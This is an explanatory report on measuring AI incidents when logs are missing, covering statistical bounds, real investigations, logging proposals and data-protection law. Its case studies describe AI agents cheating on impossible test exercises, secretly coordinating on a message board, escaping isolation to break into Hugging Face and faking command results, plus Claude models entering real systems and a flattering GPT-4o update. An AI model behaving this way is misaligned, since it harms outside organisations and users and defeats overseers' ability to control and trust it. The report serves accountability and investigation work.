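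A zero data retention contract doesn't guarantee that the customer keeps a log. Anthropic only recommends that Foundry customers log their activity for at least thirty days. Google has a feature that writes requests and responses to a table in the customer's database, but it is off by default, and Google tells customers who want zero data retention not to enable it. A hospital that followed this advice would not have a copy that it could have controlled itself.

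If the hospital group does have a log, it may not want to give it to the developer. The log contains confidential patient information and could show that staff acted on bad advice, which would interest the patients' lawyers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many of the company's customers must follow strict rules on who may see material such as legal advice and drug-safety reports. The group could search the log itself and send the developer only a count of wrong answers. The developer would then have to trust the group's method, which may differ from the one the developer used for its other customers.

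Cloud companies can put some pressure on customers they suspect of misuse. Amazon may ask customers about their use of Bedrock and suspend those who do not reply. Microsoft may ask a customer to turn human review back on, and can limit access if abuse continues. These powers are meant for customers who break the rules, and would be poorly suited to a case in which a hospital did nothing wrong but received bad advice from the developer's model.

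### How much traffic is under ZDR?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of its traffic that is under ZDR. The available hints are about customers rather than requests. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about its newer safeguards, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Demand for ZDR is evidently strong among large regulated firms, but a bank may send millions of requests a day or only a few hundred.

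The developers could work out how much of their direct customers' usage is under ZDR, since they know which customers have it and how many tokens each one uses. Outsiders have no such figure for the industry, and a developer's own total may leave out requests that Amazon, Google or Microsoft handled.

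## How far can an estimate be trusted when part of the traffic is missing?

If investigators know when the faulty model was live, when deletion stopped and how much traffic was under ZDR, they can calculate what share of the conversations survives. The total number of harmful responses is harder to estimate because it depends on conversations nobody can read any more. Investigators have to make an assumption about those conversations, but they can calculate how much the result depends on it.

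### Calculating the observed share

Suppose the faulty behaviour was live for T days, counted from day 0, and the developer stopped deletion on day D, when the behaviour had already ended (so D is at least T). If logs last R days, everything from before day D − R is gone. The surviving logs run from day D − R to day T, so the surviving part of the exposure window is

(T − D + R) / T

If the result is below 0, nothing survives. If it is above 1, everything does.

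In a hypothetical incident, a faulty model gives 10 million responses at an even rate over 60 days. The developer keeps logs for 30 days and stops deletion on day 75. Logs from before day 45 are gone, so only those from the last 15 days of the incident survive. The formula gives the surviving share as (60 − 75 + 30)/60, or a quarter.

Each day of delay loses another sixtieth of the window. If the developer had stopped deletion on day 60, half the logs would have survived, and if it had waited until day 90, none would have. With Google's 55-day retention, two thirds would have survived if deletion had stopped on day 75. In the warfarin case, the developer stopped deletion on the day it withdrew the update, so D equals T and the formula simplifies to R/T, which is just over half.

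The formula uses numbers of days, although an error rate is calculated from responses. If daily traffic had doubled for the last 15 days, the surviving quarter of the window would have contained 40% of the responses. The developer can correct for this with its daily usage counts, which are kept longer than the text.

In the example, 40% of the traffic was under zero data retention (ZDR) and left no logs. A quarter of the logs for the other 60% survive, so the observed share, s, is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%, or 1.5 million of the 10 million responses. Nobody can examine the other 8.5 million, because the logs for 4.5 million have expired and 4 million were never logged. A developer with several products would repeat the calculation for each retention period and add up the results.

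### Scaling up from 300 cases

The developer searches the 1.5 million surviving responses and finds 300 harmful ones, a rate of one in 5,000. The rate in the whole traffic is a weighted average:

p = s·pₒ + (1 − s)·pᵤ

Here pₒ is the rate in the observed part and pᵤ is the unknown rate in the rest. The simplest approach is to assume the two rates are equal and divide 300 by 0.15, which gives 2,000 harmful responses. The developer has found 300 of these and inferred the other 1,700.

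A conventional margin of error would put the total between roughly 1,800 and 2,200. That range treats the surviving logs as a random sample, so it covers only chance variation and not any systematic difference between the surviving logs and the lost ones.

The figure of 300 may also be wrong. If a classifier wrongly marks one harmless response in 10,000, it will produce about 150 false cases among 1.5 million responses, so staff need to check the cases it finds. Classifiers also miss cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations before the main analysis. In a validation test, this step wrongly discarded just over 10% of the relevant ones.

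### Limits that need no assumption

Nobody can observe pᵤ, but it can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting those two values into the formula gives the lowest and highest possible overall rates:

s·pₒ ≤ p ≤ s·pₒ + (1 − s)

The lower limit applies if none of the unseen responses was harmful, and the upper limit applies if all of them were. The economist Charles Manski proposed this kind of analysis in 1989. It is part of partial identification, the study of what researchers can conclude from data that don't determine a single answer. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) derives the same limits for any random sample with some outcomes missing.

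In the example, the limits are 300 and 8,500,300 harmful responses. The lower limit is useful because the incident was at least that large if the developer marked the 300 cases correctly. The upper limit is almost useless. As a share of all traffic, the gap between the limits always equals the missing share, here 85%. With ten times as many users, the developer would have 15 million logs to search, but the gap would still be 85%.

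Election polls can be missing an even larger share of their data. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) reanalysed a New York Times/Siena College poll in which about 1.4% of the voters called took part. By the usual method, Donald Trump had 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who did not answer, the result was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The 50.1% is the midpoint of the range, which Dominitz and Manski recommend because it minimises the largest possible error. That rule does not suit rare harms. In the AI example, the midpoint is about 4.25 million harmful responses, which nobody would believe after finding one in 5,000.

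The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case approach to surveys in 1954, but by 1977, as Manski recounts, he thought the resulting values were too large to be useful. His criticism is fair for the upper limit when a harm is rare and most of the logs are gone, but the limits are more informative when the harm is common or little is missing. In a Zambian health survey, 31.8% of participants had no HIV test result. Leacy, Floyd and colleagues calculated in *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* (2017) that between 11.7% and 43.5% of participants had HIV, whatever the missing results were.

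The limits are also useful in the warfarin case, because even the lower one would justify a warning. A quarter of the surviving answers about painkillers were wrong. If people asked such questions at an even rate, between 14% and 58% of the answers to API customers on ordinary terms were wrong.

### Choosing a plausible range

To narrow the range, investigators can express the unseen rate as k times the seen rate. In the example, the total is then 300 + 1,700k. This gives 1,150 if the unseen rate was half the seen rate, 8,800 if it was five times as high, and 17,300 if it was ten times as high. Trying different assumptions like this is called sensitivity analysis.

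Justifying the multiples is difficult. Leacy and colleagues based theirs partly on a study in Malawi in which researchers offered people HIV tests in three successive years and could see how earlier results affected later refusals. When they assumed that the odds of infection were up to five times as high among untested people as among similar people who took the test, their estimate rose from 18.1% to 24.9%.

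An AI developer could look at how much the rate of harm varies by subject. *Who's in Charge?* measured how often Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% in health and under 1% in software development. If most surviving logs were about software and most missing ones about health, a rate five times higher in the missing logs would be unsurprising. Five is therefore a reasonable multiple to try, though the true one could be higher.

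Investigators can also use different multiples for different kinds of missing logs. At the seen rate, the expired logs would have contained 900 harmful responses and the ZDR traffic 800. Suppose the investigators think the rate in the expired logs was between half and twice the seen rate, because those logs came from the same customers, but allow a range of half to five times for ZDR traffic. The total is then between 1,150 and 6,100. They could test the ZDR range by asking ZDR customers to search their own records. If customers who received a million of the responses found 100 harmful ones, their rate would be half the seen rate. The customers who agreed to search might still differ from those who refused.

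If a decision depends on a threshold, investigators can work out how high the rate of harm in the missing traffic would have to be to cross it. Suppose the developer would notify a regulator if there were more than 5,000 harmful responses. The total passes 5,000 when the rate in the missing traffic is about 2.8 times the rate in the traffic they can see, so investigators only have to judge whether a multiple that high is plausible. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. Leacy and colleagues suggest that it can be easier than choosing a range when there is a clear hypothesis to test. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* recommends judging the tipping point against the smallest difference that matters to patients rather than a fixed number. In an AI incident, a multiple of 2.8 might be alarming for serious bleeding but unimportant for rude answers.

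### Why the missing conversations may be different

Simple scaling is reliable if data are missing at random, so that a harmful response was as likely to survive as a harmless one. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible for data that researchers merely observe. AI logs are often missing not at random, which means that whether a record is missing is linked to what investigators want to measure.

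The rate of harmful responses could be much higher or lower in the missing traffic than in the traffic the developer can see, partly because businesses and consumers use models differently. In an early analysis of its API traffic, Anthropic found that 77% of business use was automated, compared with about half of the use of Claude.ai. A company's software may send the same template thousands of times, so a fault may produce thousands of harmful responses or none, depending on whether it affects that template. If the company has zero data retention (ZDR), the developer can't see which happened.

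In consumer apps, people may delete the chats that matter most to an investigation, such as those about an illness or a crisis. The HIV survey had a similar problem, because 42% of the men who said they were HIV-positive refused the test, compared with 29% of those who said they were negative. The people tested were therefore healthier than the population they were supposed to represent.

Late logs can also misrepresent early behaviour. In the example, all the surviving logs come from days 45 to 60. By then, the developer may have partly fixed the fault, or users who had seen screenshots of it may have started to provoke it for fun. People also ask about different things at different times of year. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May, according to Anthropic (2026). If a fault affected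 tax advice and only the May logs survived, simple scaling would greatly underestimate the harm in April.

An estimate can be far off even when a large number of logs survive. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared surveys with the official count of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021, while a survey of about 1,000 people that recruited respondents more carefully was only about four points off. For April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. Its error also grew over time, so it exaggerated how fast people were being vaccinated. A developer that compares biased logs from before and after a fix could misjudge the fix in the same way.

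The same paper uses a formula for the error of an average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the number of all responses, n is the number in the surviving record, σ measures how much the responses vary, and ρ is the correlation between whether a response survived and whether it was harmful. If the true total in the AI example were 8,800, the simple estimate of 2,000 would be less than a quarter of it, even though ρ would be only about −0.01, a very weak correlation. Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ because they had the official count of vaccinations, but investigators of an AI incident rarely have an independent count.

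### What reweighting can repair

Metadata can correct for some of these differences. Suppose the surviving logs contain 1 million responses from workplace software, 50 of them harmful, and 500,000 from apps for the public, 250 of them harmful. Usage records show that each kind of customer received 5 million responses during the 60 days. Applying each group's rate to its own total gives 250 + 2,500, or 2,750 harmful responses. The simple estimate of 2,000 was too low because apps for the public had a higher rate of harmful responses and were underrepresented in the surviving logs.

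The same method can correct for the day of the week. Anthropic found that personal use of its chat products rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions. If most of the surviving logs came from weekdays, investigators could give the weekend logs more weight. Any correction based on typical use would need recent figures, because habits change quickly. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2026) found that the personal share of Claude.ai conversations had risen from 35% to 42% in three months.

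Reweighting works only if the missing responses in each group resemble the surviving ones. A pharmacy's assistant and a recipe app are both apps for the public, but they receive different questions. Investigators also cannot reweight a group that left no logs. The example has no logs from ZDR customers or from the first 45 days, so the estimate of 2,750 treats a hospital with ZDR like an ordinary customer in the last two weeks. Dominitz and Manski show that if researchers know nothing about the people who did not answer, weighting does not narrow the worst-case limits.

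Survey estimates can remain well off even after adjustment. Bradley and colleagues found that a US Census Bureau survey was still more than ten points too high in late May 2021, although the bureau had weighted it by education and race, among other things. In the HIV survey, 17.1% of those tested were positive. Adjusting for about twenty characteristics, such as age, region, wealth and symptoms, raised the estimate only to 17.5%. Adding one closely related fact, what people said about their own HIV status, raised it to 18.1%, a larger change than all the other characteristics made together.

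For an AI incident, the equivalent would be a topic label that an automatic system had attached to each conversation at the time. If the developer knew how many ZDR conversations were about medicine, it could weight the surviving logs by topic without the missing text. It would still have to assume that the model answered medical questions equally well in the ZDR conversations and the logged ones.

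That assumption can also help when one product has better records than another. Suppose 90% of the warfarin questions in the developer's own app survive, and the model answered 24% of these wrongly. The worst-case limits for the app's error rate are then about 22% and 32%. If the model had the same error rate for API customers, their range would shrink from 14–58% to 22–32%. But if the pharmacy chain's own instructions helped cause the bad advice, the two rates may differ, and the narrower range could be wrong.

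### What if the search finds nothing?

Suppose the developer had found no harmful responses among the 1.5 million. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives an upper limit for the rate. If something does not happen in n independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no cases at a rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 1.5 million responses, the limit is about two per million.

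Only responses in which the harm could have occurred should count towards n. If the surviving logs contain 160 questions about warfarin and painkillers and no wrong answers, the limit is 3/160, or about 1.9%, however many other conversations the developer has searched. Drug-safety researchers use the rule in the same way for subgroups of patients, such as one sex or age group, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

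The search must also be able to find the harm. When researchers read that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took the drug, and for how long. Repeated requests from the same software are not independent trials, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated conversations.

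A rate of at most two per million would mean at most 20 harmful responses among all 10 million. But the rule supports that figure only if the surviving logs resemble the missing ones. If the developer had fixed the fault on day 40 without realising it, the logs from days 45 to 60 would contain no harmful responses, even if there had been thousands earlier. The developer could correctly report that it found no harmful responses in the 15% it examined, but not that there were none overall.

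### Reporting the estimate

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range, so that readers can decide which ones to accept. For the invented incident, the results would be:

| Assumption about the 8.5 million unseen responses | Total harmful responses |
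|---|---|
| None | 300 to 8,500,300 |
| At most one in 100 was harmful | 300 to 85,300 |
| The rate was between half and five times the seen rate | 1,150 to 8,800 |
| As above, but no more than twice the seen rate in expired logs | 1,150 to 6,100 |
| The rate was the same as the seen rate | 2,000 |

The developer could run the withdrawn model on many kinds of test question. If it gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of even the most difficult kind, that might support the limit of one in 100. But users may have asked questions that the test did not include. Manski points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* that better evidence can make it easier to choose assumptions, though it does not remove the need to choose.

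The report should also give the number of cases found, the number of responses examined and the reasons for the missing ones. It should make clear that it counts responses, not people. A short public statement could read:

> The model gave 10 million responses while the fault was live. We could examine 1.5 million of them, all from the last 15 days and from customers without zero data retention, and found 300 that were harmful. If harmful responses were equally common in the rest, there were about 2,000 in total. We think they may have been between half and five times as common, which would put the total between 1,150 and 8,800. We base that range on differences between subjects in earlier studies, and we cannot rule out a higher number.

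## What have real investigations been able to count?

Developers have published firm counts when a fault left a trace that a computer could search for, such as the wrong server in a routing record or a web address in a transcript. They have published much less when somebody had to judge what the words meant, and deletion explains only some of the missing counts.

| Case | Main record | Published count | Left unknown |
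|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's infrastructure bugs, 2025 | Routing records | Share of requests and users sent to the wrong servers | How many answers were worse as a result |
| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Saved chats and user feedback | None | How many people or conversations it affected |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Test transcripts and the agents' messages | About 1,200 agents on a message board, 700 in the attack | Their share of all the agents; most activity outside one week |
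| Claude's unauthorised access during tests, 2026 | Test transcripts | 6 runs out of 141,006 | How many runs had an open internet connection |
| Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT | The user's saved chats | Mentions of suicide and flagged messages | What caused his death; how many other users had similar chats |
| Storm-0558 email breach, 2023 | Mailbox access logs | 22 organisations, over 500 people | How the attackers got Microsoft's key |

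### Counting requests without reading them

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic published a postmortem on 17 September. The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. Routing records show which server handled each request, so Anthropic could count the misdirected requests from metadata alone. These made up 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic could also give figures for cloud companies' customers, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

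About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong server. The share of requests that went to the wrong server was far lower, because someone who sends many messages has many chances to be affected. A developer can make the same bug look small by reporting only the share of requests, or large by reporting only the share of users.

Both figures measure exposure to the routing bug. A request sent to the wrong server could still get a good answer, and routing records can't be used to tell which requests did. The other two bugs disrupted the model's choice of words, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic gave the dates and affected models for these two bugs, but not the share of requests affected.

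Anthropic also said that its privacy controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs, which made those conversations little more useful to them than deleted ones.

### Five days of flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began to reach users on 24 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

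OpenAI published no count of affected conversations or users. The closest figure is in its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure covers the whole audience, including people who did not use ChatGPT during those five days and people who made only simple requests, such as for a recipe.

The gap comes from the lack of a measure, not from deletion. The incident lasted less than a week, and ChatGPT keeps saved chats until users delete them. But OpenAI's checks before launch included no test for sycophancy, so it had no agreed line between a friendly answer and a harmful one, and no earlier rate for comparison. It could have built a classifier afterwards and run it on chats from before and after 24 April, but it published no such result.

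User feedback would have been a poor substitute, because people who enjoy a harmful answer don't report it. The small group of users who tried the new model in a trial before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI also thinks that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

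In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of AI agents exercises from a test called ExploitGym. It meant to keep each agent isolated. Some exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

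OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records at its offices for six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

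The first number is close to a plain count of search results. OpenAI searched the transcripts of 7 to 13 July for the message board's address and found it in 1,196 of them. The second number depends on a model's judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 transcripts and marked agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could check only a small part of this work. The researchers found several errors by their AI assistants, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them.

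The researchers did measure how much they were missing. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, and the contents of the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

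Wijk and colleagues then received the larger set, sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They found a likely author for six more. They conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one of the 100 messages unattributed, the lower end of the usual margin of error is just under 95%.

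Few investigators of an AI incident have been able to check their observed share in this way. The check worked because the message board was a second record, which OpenAI had not assembled by searching for the signs used to find the first set of transcripts. Without it, investigators counting from the first set could have found at most about 285 attackers, well under half the later figure.

Even the larger set had gaps, because the latest part of an agent's transcript disappeared when its virtual computer was reset, and some other transcripts ended early. The researchers estimate they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. The fakes the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to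 find.

Outsiders still can't calculate what share of the agents misbehaved, because OpenAI withheld the exact number launched. The share that used the message board would be about 6% if there were 20,000 agents and 2% if there were 60,000.

OpenAI also set the dates of the review. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the researchers read came from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) describes the review as covering only that last week. The figure of 1,200 therefore covers one message board for about one week, although agents had been leaving each other messages since May and some broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

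It is unclear whether the earlier messages still exist. OpenAI told the researchers that it had switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July, which erased the messages on a previous board. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that it took the old server offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI still has the old one's data. In that case, a later investigation could count the earlier activity too.

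The researchers couldn't ask the main model new questions either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't test an explanation by rerunning the model with different instructions.

### Six test runs out of 141,006

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own past tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the second day, staff had found three incidents across six runs, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding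 between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments.

The earliest incident dated from April, but if Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after thirty days, a search on 23 July would have covered only those from 23 June onwards. Complaints would not have made up for the missing transcripts, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

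Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that rate has the same weakness as dividing bad warfarin answers by all requests. The error involved environments from one supplier, and Anthropic doesn't state how many runs used an environment with an open connection. If 2,000 did, the rate among them was about one in 333. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it searched the transcripts or how many incidents it might have missed. It was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

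The number of runs is a poor measure of the number of victims. In one run, Claude published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside computers. Four runs affected a single organisation, where Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

The search also covered only Anthropic's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. A full count of such actions by Claude would have to combine the records of everyone who tests it.

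### What one complete transcript can prove

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family then found thousands of logs of his conversations with ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), and sued OpenAI. These logs came from the user's side, so the family did not have to wait for OpenAI to search its records.

The complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press, lists 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. It also states that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The number of messages counted as alarming therefore depends on the confidence threshold.

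OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That figure is consistent with the 1,275 mentions, because a message that urges someone to call a crisis line may well mention suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. To settle that, someone has to read each exchange in context and decide what a safe answer would have been.

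A complete and authentic transcript is strong evidence of what the model wrote to one person and when, but it can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI argues that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and points out that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. His family's case rests on how the model answered him after that. Both sides can use the transcript as evidence, but neither can prove causation by counting the words in it.

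It also does not show how many other people had similar conversations. The public knows about this case because a family found the logs and went to court, and such cases are likely to be among the most severe.

### An email breach and the logs that revealed it

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins depend on logs in much the same way. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a Microsoft signing key to forge the credentials that open email accounts. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Accused of Cascade of Errors in 2013 Chinese Outlook Attack* (2024), whose headline gives the wrong year for the attack, reports that it affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and that the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

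The State Department discovered the intrusion through enhanced logs of access to its mailboxes, according to BTW Media. At the time, Microsoft supplied those logs only with its more expensive licences, so a customer with a cheaper licence could not have made the same discovery. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the breach, recommended that cloud companies give every customer a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge. Directions on Microsoft (2024), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, told organisations to ask for all their log data at no extra charge.

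Those logs were good evidence of which mailboxes the attackers had opened, but investigators never established how the attackers had obtained the key. Microsoft said in September 2023 that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. Like the developer in the warfarin case, Microsoft could describe much of the damage but lacked the record that would explain its cause.

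### Are test runs really easier to count?

The two investigations of test runs produced more detailed counts of misbehaviour than any of the cases involving the public. This is to be expected, because a developer owns its test transcripts, which often include the model's written reasoning, and has no user privacy to protect or zero data retention contracts to follow. Anthropic could search months of tests in two days, and OpenAI could show outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

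The routing bug is the clearest exception. It affected customers, including those of two cloud companies, but Anthropic measured it to a fraction of a percent because the fault was visible in metadata. Consumer chats can also be measured, as in the study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. Test runs have the greatest advantage when the harm is in the wording of an answer and the text belongs to a business customer.

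The kind of misbehaviour may also explain part of the advantage. A break-in involves addresses, passwords and commands, which are easy to search for, whereas flattery is harder to search for because it is a matter of degree. A fairer comparison would look for the same fault in both settings, such as wrong advice about warfarin in a developer's tests and in its customers' traffic. None of these investigations made that comparison. Only a handful of them exist, and the developers chose most of what was published.

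Even when organizations kept records, they did not always read them in time. A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

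### Which records do researchers want developers to keep?

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store the complete inputs and outputs of a model and of the software around it for an initial period, and extend that period if an investigation begins. Each record should include the time, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the model version. They suggest longer storage from the start where mistakes are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. Longer storage would help with harms that appear too slowly for a thirty-day window, but only if developers can predict which uses are risky. They would probably identify a pharmacy chain's assistant as risky, but might not identify a general chatbot that a user asks about ibuprofen.

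They accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, and argue that strict conditions for getting it could at least reduce misuse by the customers who have it. That is reasonable, but the conditions would do little about accidents, because the hospital group would pass any sensible vetting and its nurses would still receive the wrong advice.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as an example of an incident where outsiders lack information. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. The public advisories don't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's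 reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed. To rerun the incident, an investigator would also need the exact model version and its settings.

A large amount of text can be hard to use if nothing connects its parts. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) considers an agent that makes a bank transfer. An investigator may need to establish which account number the agent submitted, where that number had appeared before, and which document the agent cited for it. An analyst, human or AI, may guess the connection correctly, but that guess is not evidence. The paper recommends keeping the identifiers that link records along with the text.

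The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to check the clock. In a test on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. There was also no shared identifier for looking up who wrote a message, so AI assistants had to search the transcripts to find out.

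*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log an agent's tool calls and reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved documents influenced it. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the coordinating system responsible for keeping their records consistent. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had organised themselves on a message board that OpenAI did not intend to exist, so no operator was coordinating them and keeping their records consistent.

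Another proposal is to make logs tamper-evident, so that any later change leaves a visible trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working prototype that records events from a model's training through its use, though its effect on real audits remains to be studied. Such a log would reveal if an administrator or an agent had altered an old entry. It would not have exposed the faked results in the OpenAI transcripts, because those were already false when the system recorded them. To catch them, investigators would need a separate record of what the computer actually did, kept where the agent could not reach it.

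## What does the law require companies to keep, and to delete?

No general law in the EU or the United States requires a developer to keep ordinary chat and API logs in case something goes wrong. European privacy law pushes developers to delete them. Companies mostly have to keep records only once they expect a lawsuit or a regulator issues an order, and by then a developer that keeps logs for thirty days may have deleted the relevant ones. The EU has passed a rule that will require companies to keep logs from some AI systems for six months, but it takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

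### Duties to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, including chats linked to an account. Under its storage limitation principle (Article 5), a company may keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing it requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so each company chooses one and must be able to justify it. A thirty-day abuse log and an eighteen-month chat history can therefore both be lawful. A developer could probably justify keeping logs longer for investigating incidents if it showed that thirty days was too short, but the mere possibility that the data might be useful one day would not be enough.

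Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, which gives developers a reason to de-identify chats they want to keep. Removing the name often isn't enough, because a chat about a man who takes warfarin and keeps bees in a particular village could still identify him.

Article 17 gives users the right to erasure, which lets them ask a company to erase their data, for example because the company no longer needs the data. The company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse to the extent that it needs the data for a legal claim or must keep the data under the law of the EU or a member state. If the warfarin patient threatened to sue, the developer could keep his conversation even if he later asked to have it deleted. The developer would find it harder to refuse deletion requests from everyone else who used its app in March, since most of their chats have nothing to do with the claim.

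Of these exceptions, a developer under a US court order would have to rely on the one for legal claims, because the order is not an obligation under EU law. US courts can order a company to produce evidence even when a foreign law forbids it, as the Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987). A developer with European users can therefore face a US order to keep a chat and a European demand to erase it.

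The GDPR also lets people ask a company to keep data. Under Article 18, if a company no longer needs a person's data but that person needs it for a legal claim, he can have the company store the data without using it for anything else. In Europe, the warfarin patient could have used this right to have the pharmacy chain save his conversation, provided he asked before the chain deleted it.

When a developer handles text for a business customer, it usually acts as a data processor and must follow the customer's instructions. When the contract ends, it must delete or return the data, unless EU or national law requires it to store them. To keep the text for its own defence in a lawsuit, the developer needs its own legal basis.

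Contracts add limits, such as zero data retention (ZDR) and confidentiality clauses. A legal duty to keep or disclose data usually overrides these clauses, but a company's own wish to investigate does not. If the developer had started logging the hospital group's requests on 24 April without permission, it would have broken the contract, even if the logs would have helped patients.

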